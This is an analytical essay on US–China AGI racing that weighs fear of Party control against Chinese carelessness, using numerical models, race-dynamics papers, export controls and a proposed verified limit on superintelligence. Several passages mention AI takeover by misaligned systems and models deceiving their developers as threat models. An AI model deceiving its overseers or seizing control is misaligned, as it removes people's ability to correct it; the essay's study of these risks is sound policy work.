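People who are indifferent between American and Chinese control of AGI also argue that a Party obsessed with its own power would act quickly against a system it couldn't control. This argument concerns carelessness with AI, and doesn't show that the Party would be a better owner of a safe AGI. The other arguments make a fairly strong case that the American advantage is smaller than advocates claim, and a weaker case that there is no advantage.

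### Replies that depend on American institutions

One reply is that even a serious risk of American autocracy is better than an autocracy that already exists. A simple calculation supports this if constitutional government with a safe AGI is worth 1, catastrophe is worth 0, and both Party rule and an American autocracy are worth 0.5. If an American lead had a 20 per cent chance of ending in autocracy, its expected value would be 0.9. Its advantage over Party rule would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, and *v*, the relative value of a Party-led future, would rise from 0.5 to about 0.56. With a 50 per cent chance of autocracy, the advantage would be 0.25.

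On these assumptions, the advantage disappears only if American autocracy is certain. A lower chance would be enough if an American autocrat were worse than the Party, perhaps because people who seize power tend to be more ruthless than those who rise through an existing system. If his rule were worth 0.2, the advantage would disappear once the chance of autocracy reached 62.5 per cent. This reply therefore depends on American checks on power having a reasonable chance of surviving AGI, but they don't have to be reliable.

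Another reply is that critics confuse the American state with its present government, and that voters who distrust this president can hope for a better one. This reply requires a free election after AGI arrives and a loser who hands over control of it. Amodei's imagined country of geniuses appears around 2027, and Anthropic's paper describes 2028, but the next president does not take office until January 2029. If those dates are right, the present administration would decide who gives orders to the first AGI and what the system does when those orders conflict with the law. A later president might inherit those arrangements or, in the worst case, never take office. Critics also point to continuity in foreign policy. Biden and Trump both firmly supported Israel, for example, so a change of president may not reassure people abroad.

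People also point to the elections, courts and press that still constrain American leaders. The Anthropic dispute shows that these checks work, but also how AI might weaken them. Reporters obtained an internal Anthropic post about the dispute within a week because someone inside leaked it. An agency staffed by obedient AI would have far fewer people who could leak anything. Elections would be less of a check if only the incumbent had the best AI for planning campaigns and persuading voters.

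Courts are slow, and the parties were still arguing in November over the formal determination Hegseth made in March. In April the Washington court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed financial harm to one company against the department's need for AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. In its September ruling, Steptoe explains, the court resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. A government that described AGI as a race for survival could ask for the same deference on nearly everything related to AGI. Rulings also have an effect only if officials, or the machines that replace them, carry them out.

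These checks are strong today and are a good reason to prefer an American AGI to a Chinese one if both arrived tomorrow. They would be a better reason if Congress limited domestic surveillance and, before any robot army existed, required several people to approve its use. Neither measure would require the United States to build AGI faster.

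## How much of the case rests on control and how much on carelessness

If American institutions hold up well enough for a safe US-led future to deserve its place at the top of the scale, the control rationale and the carelessness rationale could each supply part of the case for an American lead. Anyone willing to put numbers on their beliefs can use simple arithmetic to work out how much each contributes. The numbers in the next two parts are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

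### Dividing the gain from an American lead

Let r_U be the chance of catastrophe if the United States leads, and r_C the chance if China leads. On the scale used for *v*, an American lead is worth 1 − r_U on average. A Chinese lead is worth *v*(1 − r_C). The gain from an American lead, D, is the difference:

D = (1 − r_U) − *v*(1 − r_C)

The same quantity can be written as two parts:

D = (1 − *v*)(1 − r_C) + (r_C − r_U)

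The part before the plus sign is the control part, the loss from safe Party rule (1 − *v*) times the chance that a Chinese lead ends safely. The rest is the carelessness part, the extra chance of catastrophe under a Chinese lead.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent under an American lead and 30 per cent under a Chinese one. If *v* is 0.5, D is 0.55 and control accounts for 0.35 of it, or 64 per cent. If *v* is 0.9, D is 0.27 and control accounts for 0.07 of it, or 26 per cent. Two people who agree exactly about Chinese carelessness can therefore disagree about whether it makes up most of the case for an American lead or about a third of it.

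These percentages depend partly on how the loss is divided. D also equals (1 − *v*)(1 − r_U) + *v*(r_C − r_U), and if the first term is again counted as control, control's share rises to 82 per cent at a *v* of 0.5 and 33 per cent at 0.9. The two methods differ in how they treat the 20 cases in 100 in which China would cause a catastrophe and the United States would not. At a *v* of 0.5, half the value of those futures would be lost under Party rule even if the Party were careful. The 64 per cent figure counts the whole loss in those cases as carelessness, while the 82 per cent figure counts only the half that a careful Party would have avoided.

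Both figures are reasonable measures, but of different changes. If Beijing became exactly as careful as Washington (the test applied earlier to the advocates' texts), 82 per cent of the gain would remain. If Party rule became as good as American leadership but Chinese laboratories stayed careless, 64 per cent of the gain would disappear.

One participant in an online discussion tentatively attributed two-fifths of the harm of a Chinese win to a higher risk of an AI takeover and three-fifths to a worse future without one. With the catastrophe risks used here, that split would imply a *v* of between 0.57 and 0.75, depending on how the two shares are calculated. The participant added that China is more likely to win if the race is close, and that a close race is more dangerous whoever wins. Some of the gap between r_C and r_U may therefore come from the closeness of the race rather than from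 anything Chinese developers do. If closeness explained half of the 20-point gap, Chinese carelessness would account for at most 18 per cent of D at a *v* of 0.5 and 37 per cent at 0.9.

### How much extra risk the gain would justify

Premise 6 compares this gain with the danger that racing adds. Suppose the United States has a 70 per cent chance of leading if it doesn't race and a 90 per cent chance if it does, and that racing adds *d* to the chance of catastrophe whichever country leads. Racing then gains 0.2 × D. It costs *d* times the average worth of the safe futures it destroys, which are worth 1 in nine cases out of ten and *v* in the tenth. Racing pays only while

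*d* < 0.2 × D / (0.9 + 0.1*v*)

The table gives that limit in percentage points, assuming that an American lead carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe before racing adds any.

| Relative value, *v* | Limit if China is equally careful (10% risk) | Limit if China is careless (30% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 11.6 |
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |

When *v* is 0, Chinese carelessness doesn't change the limit, because a Party-led future is worth no more than a catastrophe. When *v* is 0.9, carelessness triples the limit. Evidence about Chinese safety practice should therefore matter a great deal to someone who thinks life under the Party would be tolerable, but very little to someone who thinks it would be almost as bad as extinction.

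Few people have tried to estimate *d*. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that pausing carries no catastrophic risk and that racing towards superintelligence carries a 15 per cent risk. If racing did add 15 percentage points of risk, it would be worthwhile only for someone with a *v* below 0.23 if China were careful, or below 0.29 if China were careless. If racing added five points, those thresholds would rise to 0.73 and 0.93.

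The 15 per cent comes from surveys of AI researchers. In one of them, between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a very bad outcome. But these surveys asked about advanced AI in general, so they are weak evidence about how much of the danger comes from haste. The paper is also an unreviewed preprint, and its co-authors include Aguirre, whose institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

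The acceptable extra risk also depends on how likely catastrophe is without a race. If both countries already faced a 55 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 10 per cent, every limit in the "equally careful" column would halve, because a safe future for either country to lead would be half as likely. People who think alignment is very hard should therefore accept less extra risk to beat China than people who think it is easier, even if both groups hate the Party equally.

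The rise from 70 to 90 per cent is the number in the calculation most favourable to racing. In *Counter Considerations on AI Arms Races*, an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates the claim that the United States could gain a decisive strategic advantage from the claim that trying would still be its best option after rivals had responded. He cites the Manhattan Project, which led the Soviet Union to build its own bomb. If China also sped up, and racing raised the American chance only from 70 to 75 per cent, the limit at a *v* of 0.5 with a careful China would fall from 9.5 points to 2.6. Racing would probably also add more risk, since both countries would be hurrying.

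Mateusz also doubts that a lead would settle whose values prevail. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to impose the governments it wanted. If leading in AGI decided the political future only half the time, the control part of D would halve and the carelessness part would stay the same. At a *v* of 0.5, control would then account for 47 per cent of the gain instead of 64.

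### Racing to the Precipice

In the calculation so far, the danger of a race is separate from the fear of losing it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, connects the two.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and the chance that this AI causes no disaster equals the team's level of safety. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. Enmity is therefore 1 − *v* from the team's point of view.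 The model leaves out enmity above 1, which would match a *v* below 0.

One version has two teams that know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ and its level of safety *s*. The follower can finish first only if it sets its own safety below *s* − Δ. If it goes just below, its AI succeeds with a probability of almost *s* − Δ, and that is what it can expect to gain. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is better for the follower only if

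*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety at Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity. If it were any safer, the follower would cut precautions to get ahead, the leader would respond in kind, and both would keep cutting until the follower no longer had a reason to overtake. If the lead is larger than the enmity, Δ/*e* is more than 1 and the leader can be completely safe without losing.

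For example, if the lead is 0.2, it equals a fifth of the speed a team gives up by being totally safe. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is then 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. The chance falls to 60 per cent at an enmity of 0.5, and to zero at 0.2 or below. The teams' capabilities are the same in all three cases, and only how much they mind losing changes.

The size of the lead is partly luck, so Armstrong and colleagues also average over it by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and an upper limit. If that limit is 1, their formula for two teams gives a 67 per cent chance of disaster at an enmity of 1, 42 per cent at 0.5 and 10 per cent at 0.1. If the limit is 5, so that skill matters much more than corner-cutting, the chance at an enmity of 1 falls to 19 per cent. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because these percentages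 depend heavily on a simple trade of safety for speed and ignore any danger from the losing team's AI.

The paper gives every team the same enmity, but its derivation uses only the follower's. Even a leader with no particular dislike of its rival would rather win, with slightly more safety, than let a less careful rival win. So if the United States leads, how careful it can be depends on how much Beijing minds an American victory. American fear of the Party would reduce safety directly if the United States fell behind, because China, as the leader, would then have to cut precautions to discourage the United States from rushing to win. The fear can also reduce safety indirectly. If Washington says it wants a lead large enough to dominate China, Beijing has more reason to dread an American victory, and the United States then has less room to be careful.

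The model in *Racing to the Precipice* supports the claim by Amodei and Aschenbrenner that a lead can be used to improve safety. When two teams know each other's capabilities, a larger lead always allows more safety, until safety is total. Writing in ChinAI, Ding doubts that a large American lead would necessarily be safer and quotes the paper in support, but the passage he quotes is about adding more teams when each team knows only its own capability.

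A tiny lead leaves almost no room for precautions. LawAI, a law and AI institute, argues that if the United States and China are now level, they should race less rather than more. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two level teams take no precautions unless neither minds losing, so both would gain a lot from an agreement to slow down together. Armstrong and colleagues suggest such agreements, along with merging teams and sharing discoveries.

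They also find, to their surprise, that the race is safest if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With two teams, a limit of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent when both teams know both capabilities and zero when neither team knows either. A leader that doesn't know how close its rival is has less reason to cut precautions at the last moment. In practice, public tests and rankings give both countries a fairly good idea of who is ahead.

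Later models disagree about whether a greater danger of catastrophe would slow a race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that coming second is worth almost nothing (*v* is near 0) and that the loser suffers the winner's catastrophe as much as the winner does. Waiting then gives no protection, because the rival will deploy anyway and any catastrophe it causes would ruin both countries. Since the risk is the same either way, each side deploys however large the disaster might be. In the arithmetic above, *d* is then 0 and any gain from leading is enough to justify racing.

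The argument depends on the rival continuing at full speed whatever the other side does. According to Tan, a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon describes an earlier stage, when both sides can still choose whether to race. In that model, restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. One of Tan's remedies is to share the winner's prize, which in the terms used here would raise *v* for the loser.

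Roussel and colleagues use a "winner's advantage" that works much like enmity. Losing the race without a catastrophe is worth 1 minus that advantage, so the smaller the advantage, the less bad a catastrophe has to be for pausing to be rational. In their model, two countries that are nearly level tend to race. Sometimes the leader fears catastrophe enough to pause, but the follower keeps racing because it sees a chance to catch up. The winner's advantage includes how quickly a win turns into military power, so it measures more than dislike of a rival's politics.

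A race can also persist without any fear of the Party, because American laboratories would still have competitors. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that seek profit. When the danger is low enough, racing is stable, and if the firms start level, no stable outcome has both of them holding back permanently. Safety research that advances almost as fast as AI does not remove the racing outcome.

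### niplav's simulation

niplav (2024), in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, put both fears into one calculation. niplav, who writes under that name, used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain quantity at random many times and averages the results. Extinction is worth 0, and transformative AI built by an unhurried multinational project is worth 1 on average.

| Outcome | Average value if no catastrophe | Average chance of catastrophe |
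|---|---|---|
| The US wins a race | 0.95 | 10% |
| China wins a race | 0.80 | 20% |
| The US doesn't race and China builds it | 0.85 | 15% |
| A multinational project builds it | 1.00 | 2% |

niplav rated Chinese development as riskier mainly because alignment seemed to get less attention there, but kept the gap small because the difficulty of alignment may depend little on effort. The values reflect a belief that daily life under the Party is not so bad and that American officials might also seize power. They put *v* at about 0.84.

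Racing averaged 0.754 and not racing 0.722, which surprised niplav. If the United States pressed for a multinational project, the average was 0.748 with a 10 per cent chance of success and 0.774 with a 20 per cent chance. niplav concluded that advocacy beats racing if its chance of success is at least 20 per cent. That is too cautious, because niplav tried only those two figures and the same inputs give a break-even chance of about 12 per cent.

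With these inputs, an American win in the race is worth 0.215 more than a Chinese win, and control accounts for between 56 and 63 per cent of that difference. But racing beats not racing by only about 0.03, and that advantage depends on fearing both Chinese control and Chinese carelessness. If Chinese developers were as careful as American ones in a race, and five points safer still without one (the improvement niplav assumes), not racing would win by 0.81 to 0.79. If China stayed careless but a Chinese-led future were as good as an American-led one, with or without a race, the two options would be almost level at 0.81.

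The result also depends on how the simulation decides who wins. niplav put China one year behind but drew the two countries' dates separately from wide distributions, so the United States won only about 53 per cent of the races. In the comments on *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, one reader suggested drawing one date for the United States and adding a year, give or take a year, to get China's. The United States would then win about 84 per cent of the time. Racing would be worth about 0.82, and a multinational project would need a 38 per cent chance of success to match it. niplav agreed that this was a much better way to model the race.

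Another criticism is that the simulation assumes China is certain to build transformative AI first if the United States doesn't race. An American industry that only slowed down might still win, and China might slow down too. With niplav's original numbers, not racing would be the better choice if it left the United States about a 24 per cent chance of finishing first. niplav accepted that there were intermediate options but didn't know how to model them.

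Several readers objected to the structure of the calculation. One said it assumed its conclusion by treating alignment as insensitive to effort, when a race is dangerous mostly because it rewards whoever makes less effort. niplav replied that not racing was already safer in the model, by five points for China, but conceded that the effect might be larger. Another reader described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. The calculation can't capture that because it compares American choices against a fixed Chinese response. Another thought a leading country should use its advantage to reduce risk instead of hurrying to finish, and niplav said a larger American lead might reverse the result.

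One reader thought the many guessed inputs gave false precision and preferred a simple ranking of outcomes. niplav replied that a ranking isn't enough to decide whether a gamble is worth taking, because that also requires probabilities. niplav is right, and stating the inputs also let readers find the weak ones. But a 0.03 advantage that disappears when one input changes is poor support for a national policy. niplav's own estimate of the chance of doom was about 55 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the simulation.

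The multinational project also changes how fear of the Party affects the decision to race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) criticises its own model for treating defeat by a rival state as no better than destruction by AI. States would probably prefer defeat by a rival, and including that preference in the model could make breaking an agreement more tempting, because losing the resulting race would be less terrible. So a higher *v* makes racing less attractive to a country that would otherwise have to let its rival lead, but more attractive to one that could join a safe agreement instead.

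With the illustrative figures of a 10 per cent risk for both countries and five points added by racing, a race that the United States has a 90 per cent chance of winning is worth 0.77 at a *v* of 0 and 0.84 at a *v* of 0.9. Both are well below the 0.98 that niplav's project offers after its 2 per cent risk. The gap is widest for the person who fears the Party most, because that person has the most to lose if the United States loses the race. That person would also be the hardest to convince that a project that includes the Party is worth close to 0.98.

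## Which policies the argument supports if Beijing is careful

If good evidence emerged that Chinese laboratories and officials were exactly as careful as American ones, the case for an American lead would have to rest on the control rationale alone. That rationale supports a policy only if the policy would stop the Party from misusing obedient AI. An American lead would have quite different effects on repression in China, coercion abroad and lock-in.

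### What an American lead would change

To repress people at home, the Party needs capable AI in China, but it doesn't need to get it first. Suppose the United States would build AGI in three years and China six months later. If American laboratories finish six months sooner, Chinese laboratories that work independently will still finish on the original date. If they mainly copy American work, they will also finish six months sooner, and the police will be able to use the system sooner. Anthropic's own explanation of how Chinese laboratories keep up (smuggled chips, rented computing power and distillation) suggests that they copy a good deal. Faster American progress could therefore bring the repression forward.

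Winning would prevent repression in China only if Washington then kept the technology out of China or forced the Party to govern differently. Using force would require an enormous lead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, and could then intimidate Beijing or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. They think this could be very difficult.

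China's ability to coerce other countries depends on the gap between its AI and America's. Taiwan would be in much more danger if Chinese military AI were two years ahead of American military AI than if the two were level. An American lead beyond that would probably add less to Taiwan's safety, because ships, missiles and distance also matter. It would do almost nothing to stop China selling surveillance systems to other governments, since China already sells them while behind in AI.

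China would need a decisive lead in AI to establish a world state. The United States could prevent such a lead by staying close behind. An agreement that stopped both countries short of superintelligence would also prevent it. The Party would not need a lead over any other country to rule China permanently.

The control rationale is thus a strong reason not to fall far behind China but a much weaker reason to get further ahead.

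### Speeding up

The case for racing is strongest if China would otherwise overtake the United States just before a period of very rapid AI improvement. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that even then the case defeats itself. They grant its advocates' two main assumptions, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But on those assumptions, Beijing would see an American project as a threat to China's survival and have a reason to attack the data centres or chip factories before the project is finished.

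Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Beijing might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no rival to race. The United States might hide its progress, which they think unlikely because the project would need huge data centres and a lot of electricity. Or Beijing might expect to win, but only in a race so close that the Americans had no time for safety. Spying creates a similar problem. China could keep up by stealing American work, and if it couldn't, it would have more reason to attack.

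None of this depends on whether Chinese engineers are careful. A careful Beijing could fear an obedient American superintelligence for the same reason Americans fear a Chinese one.

The risk of war may be smaller than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Rendall and colleagues also oppose racing, but they find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. They expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think war would become more likely if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself, noting that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

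The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* also applies only to a race for decisive advantage. Someone can fear police surveillance or pressure on Taiwan without believing that such an advantage is possible. But those fears are weak reasons to move fast.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists five possible catastrophes: a takeover by misaligned AI, the misuse of obedient AI to dominate the world, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do as they are told. Solving alignment would prevent only the first. The others call for laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build, and a race leaves less time and encourages secrecy. This weakens premise 6 even for people who expect alignment to be easy.

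Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing damages safety research. If AI improves twice as fast, researchers can use each generation of systems for only half as long before a more capable one replaces it. Many safety tests are also useless to a laboratory that can't stop development when its system fails them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the race with a table of payoffs. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, racing alone is worth 4, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. Advocates of racing would value a race between both countries at 2 each, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower this to 1 because of the risks. Either way, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so these risks alone don't make restraint rational. Their case for restraint also depends on the claims that winning may not bring domination and that American racing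 makes China more likely to race. Both are plausible, but the first also weakens the fear that the Party would dominate everyone else.

One argument for developing AGI quickly doesn't depend on who wins the race. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long period before AGI, when governments don't know how strong their rivals are and may miscalculate. Getting through that period quickly might therefore be safer. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that rapid development already encourages companies to cut corners. Moving faster would also leave Congress less time to limit what a president could do with AGI, and the case for racing to keep AGI out of the Party's control depends on those limits.

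### Denying chips and protecting model weights

Keeping chips and trained models away from the Party addresses the feared harms more directly than racing does. It can delay repression in China and widen the military gap without requiring American laboratories to take extra risks. Chhabra told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Party close the gap. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic said the present task was largely to avoid helping the Party catch up.

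Trump suggested in November 2026 that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. That could preserve the military gap, because American forces would have better chips. It would do much less to limit repression, since a police ministry benefits from more computing power even if America has more. Someone worried mainly about the Uyghurs should therefore want stricter controls than someone worried mainly about Taiwan.

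Chip controls won't remove the cameras and databases in Xinjiang, though, which didn't need AGI. Controls matter more for systems that would read everything people write. If each of China's 1.4 billion people sent and received 10,000 words a day, software would have to process 14 trillion words daily. That would take a lot of computing power, although a small model could reduce the amount by sorting messages first and passing only suspicious ones to a better model.

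Export controls also have gaps, and governments change them. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies with American headquarters are exempt. Washington had earlier loosened its controls several times, for instance by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Rendall and colleagues take this loosening as a sign that the US government has not consistently acted as though it were in a race.

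Protecting model weights is also necessary, because if China stole a finished system, American speed would have helped the Party. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any project could be completely secure, and note that spies passed key Manhattan Project information to the Soviet Union. They add that very strict security could deter talented researchers. Gathering the work in a few guarded places would also make it easier to destroy in one attack.

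Another objection to denial is that it harms relations with Beijing. Ding has warned that chip controls may undermine cooperation on safety. Paul Triolo similarly argues in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, that the contest over chips has already held back an international framework for safe AI. This harm would matter more if Beijing were careful, because a careful government would be a better partner.

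Denying China chips would also hurt the people the policy is supposed to protect. Chips that could run a censorship system could also help hospitals find tumours, and an export rule can't easily separate the two uses. Anyone who thinks most people would live fairly well under the Party has to weigh the medical care they would lose against the surveillance the rule would delay.

Fear of Party control supports denying China better AI systems more than it supports racing. The case for racing depends on China being close to a decisive lead, while denial requires only that the Party would misuse a better system if it had one.

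### Spending the lead on safety

A country that is ahead can slow down without falling behind. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want a lead partly for this reason, and the argument about Party control of AGI determines how much of that lead they should be willing to give up.

Some precautions would barely reduce the American lead over China. Scott Alexander thinks so mainly because the United States has so much more computing power. For example, if safety rules used up 2 per cent of American computing power, an advantage of 11 times would fall to about 10.8 times. Someone who hates the idea of Party rule can support rules of that kind, but a six-month pause could use up most of a lead of several months.

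The advantage a leading country loses by pausing also depends on how fast AI is improving. If AI doubles military strength once a year, a month's delay reduces the leader's advantage from AI by about 6 per cent. If strength doubles every month, the same delay halves the advantage. The United States would therefore lose the least by pausing before rapid improvement begins. But safety work done that early would have to use weaker systems, and its results might not apply to later ones.

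A lead makes caution possible, but the leader may still not be cautious. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. If the leader would never slow down, this argument for lengthening the lead fails, however bad the Party is.

According to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter Import AI, more than 1,300 AI company employees signed a statement in the summer of 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included senior people at all the main Western laboratories. Such tools would make a slowdown possible, and they would be useful even if nobody had yet decided to slow down.

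In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators embedded in the laboratories, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, the news agency ANI reported. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment.

Of the three steps, evaluators would shorten the American lead only a little. Coordination among American companies would stop them from pushing one another to hurry, but any slowdown they agreed on would shorten the lead unless Chinese laboratories slowed down too. Only global cooperation could bind China, and fear of the Party matters most at that step.

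### A verified limit on both countries

An agreement that stopped both countries short of superintelligence would block a Chinese world state as surely as an American victory would, without giving any American president control of a decisive weapon. Katzke and Futerman argue that such an agreement is realistic because the race is a "trust dilemma". In a trust dilemma, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

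In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. A government should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give each government enough confidence to hold back.

In these payoffs, a solitary American victory is worth only a fifth as much as a deal. People who hold the control rationale usually rate that victory much higher, which makes a deal look worse. The table below shows how confident Washington would have to be that Beijing would keep a deal before holding back became the better choice. It uses the invented figures from the previous section and assumes that China is as careful as the United States. Under those figures, a country that builds superintelligence without a rival faces a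 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a race raises the risk to 15 per cent, and the United States has a 90 per cent chance of winning a race it joins.

| Relative value, *v* | Confidence needed if a deal is worth 0.98 | Confidence needed if a deal is worth 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 59% | 79% |
| 0.9 | 28% | 51% |

Someone who thinks a Party-led future would be almost worthless needs near certainty that China would keep a deal, even though Beijing is no more reckless than Washington, because they fear that China would cheat and win. If a deal were worth less than 0.9, no amount of inspection would be enough, because winning alone would be better than a deal that everyone kept. The table probably overstates the confidence needed, since it assumes that the United States would discover cheating too late to respond. Inspectors who noticed a secret project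 within weeks would give the United States time to restart its own work.

Someone might value a deal at 0.93 because the Party would go on repressing its own people. That is a fair objection, but it applies equally to an American victory unless the United States would use the victory to end the repression. Advocates who reject a deal for this reason should explain how they expect the United States to do that.

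Limits on superintelligence would also be easier to verify than limits on repression. Katzke and Futerman cite arms control research finding that treaties work best when inspectors can tell military technology from civilian technology and can check it without learning other secrets. A project to build superintelligence currently needs enormous data centres that satellites can see. Ordinary AI runs in offices, factories and police stations, so Katzke and Futerman don't expect a treaty on AI in general to work. A deal like theirs could therefore remove the most extreme fear about the Party while leaving police surveillance untouched.

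Verification may also get harder. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A limit might then hold for some years but not indefinitely, and how much it helped would depend on what the two governments did in that time.

In their RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon are less hopeful. They expect governments to keep having reasons to speed up, although in their model restraint can become stable if a catastrophe would be bad enough.

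Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed a policy that requires less trust. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he wanted the United States and China each to impose binding safety standards on its own companies, for its own protection, and to develop AI tools that people can control. He called Amodei's entente strategy a "suicide race", arguing that nobody knows how to control AGI, so whoever builds it first loses along with everyone else.

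If Beijing is careful, the Chinese half of Tegmark's proposal is more likely to happen. But his argument against racing depends on rejecting premise 1. Someone who expects AGI to be controllable will think a winner could emerge, and may ask why the United States should risk the Party winning. The controllable tools Tegmark favours could also serve the Chinese police well.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

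In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi also agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

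Bessent described the dialogue on 10 November, shortly before Trump's visit to Shenzhen for a summit of Pacific economies. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about the differences between them.

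When the leaders met on 19 November, Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. At the summit, Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

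China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The new American rule on chips in foreign data centres took effect on the day the leaders met, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. So Washington is denying China chips while talking to it about safety. The chip dispute hasn't yet stopped the talks, which is slight evidence against Ding's warning, but nothing agreed so far would limit how capable either country's AI becomes.

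Nearly everyone who accepts the control rationale can support a warning channel, because it wouldn't shrink the American lead. Sharing safety methods is harder to support, since the techniques that stop an AI from deceiving its developers would also make it more reliable at censorship. Whether Americans should share them depends mostly on whether *v* is above or below 0. If a safe Party-led future is better than a catastrophe, helping China align its AI is worthwhile, as long as it doesn't also help China pull ahead. If such a future is worse than a catastrophe, Americans should keep their alignment research secret.

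Few people who want to beat China go that far. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. American officials detested the Soviet system but still preferred that Soviet leaders keep control of their bombs.

### An alliance of democracies

Fear of Chinese Communist Party control is a reason for an alliance, which could widen the gap with China without any laboratory speeding up. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so the United States can't deny them to China on its own. Allies could also share the cost of defence against AI-assisted attacks and act as a further check on an American president.

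An alliance defined by its members' political systems, like the coalition Amodei proposes, leaves China out no matter how careful it is. The Decoder called his plan Cold War logic. Excluding China makes sense if the aim is to limit repression, but if the aim is to stop anyone from losing control of superintelligence, the alliance would leave out one of the two countries most able to build it.

A careful Beijing could meet all of the alliance's safety conditions and still fail its surveillance test. The alliance could require Beijing to pass that test before sharing chips and economic benefits, but negotiate limits on superintelligence with Beijing separately. Rendall and colleagues suggest starting more modestly, by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety.
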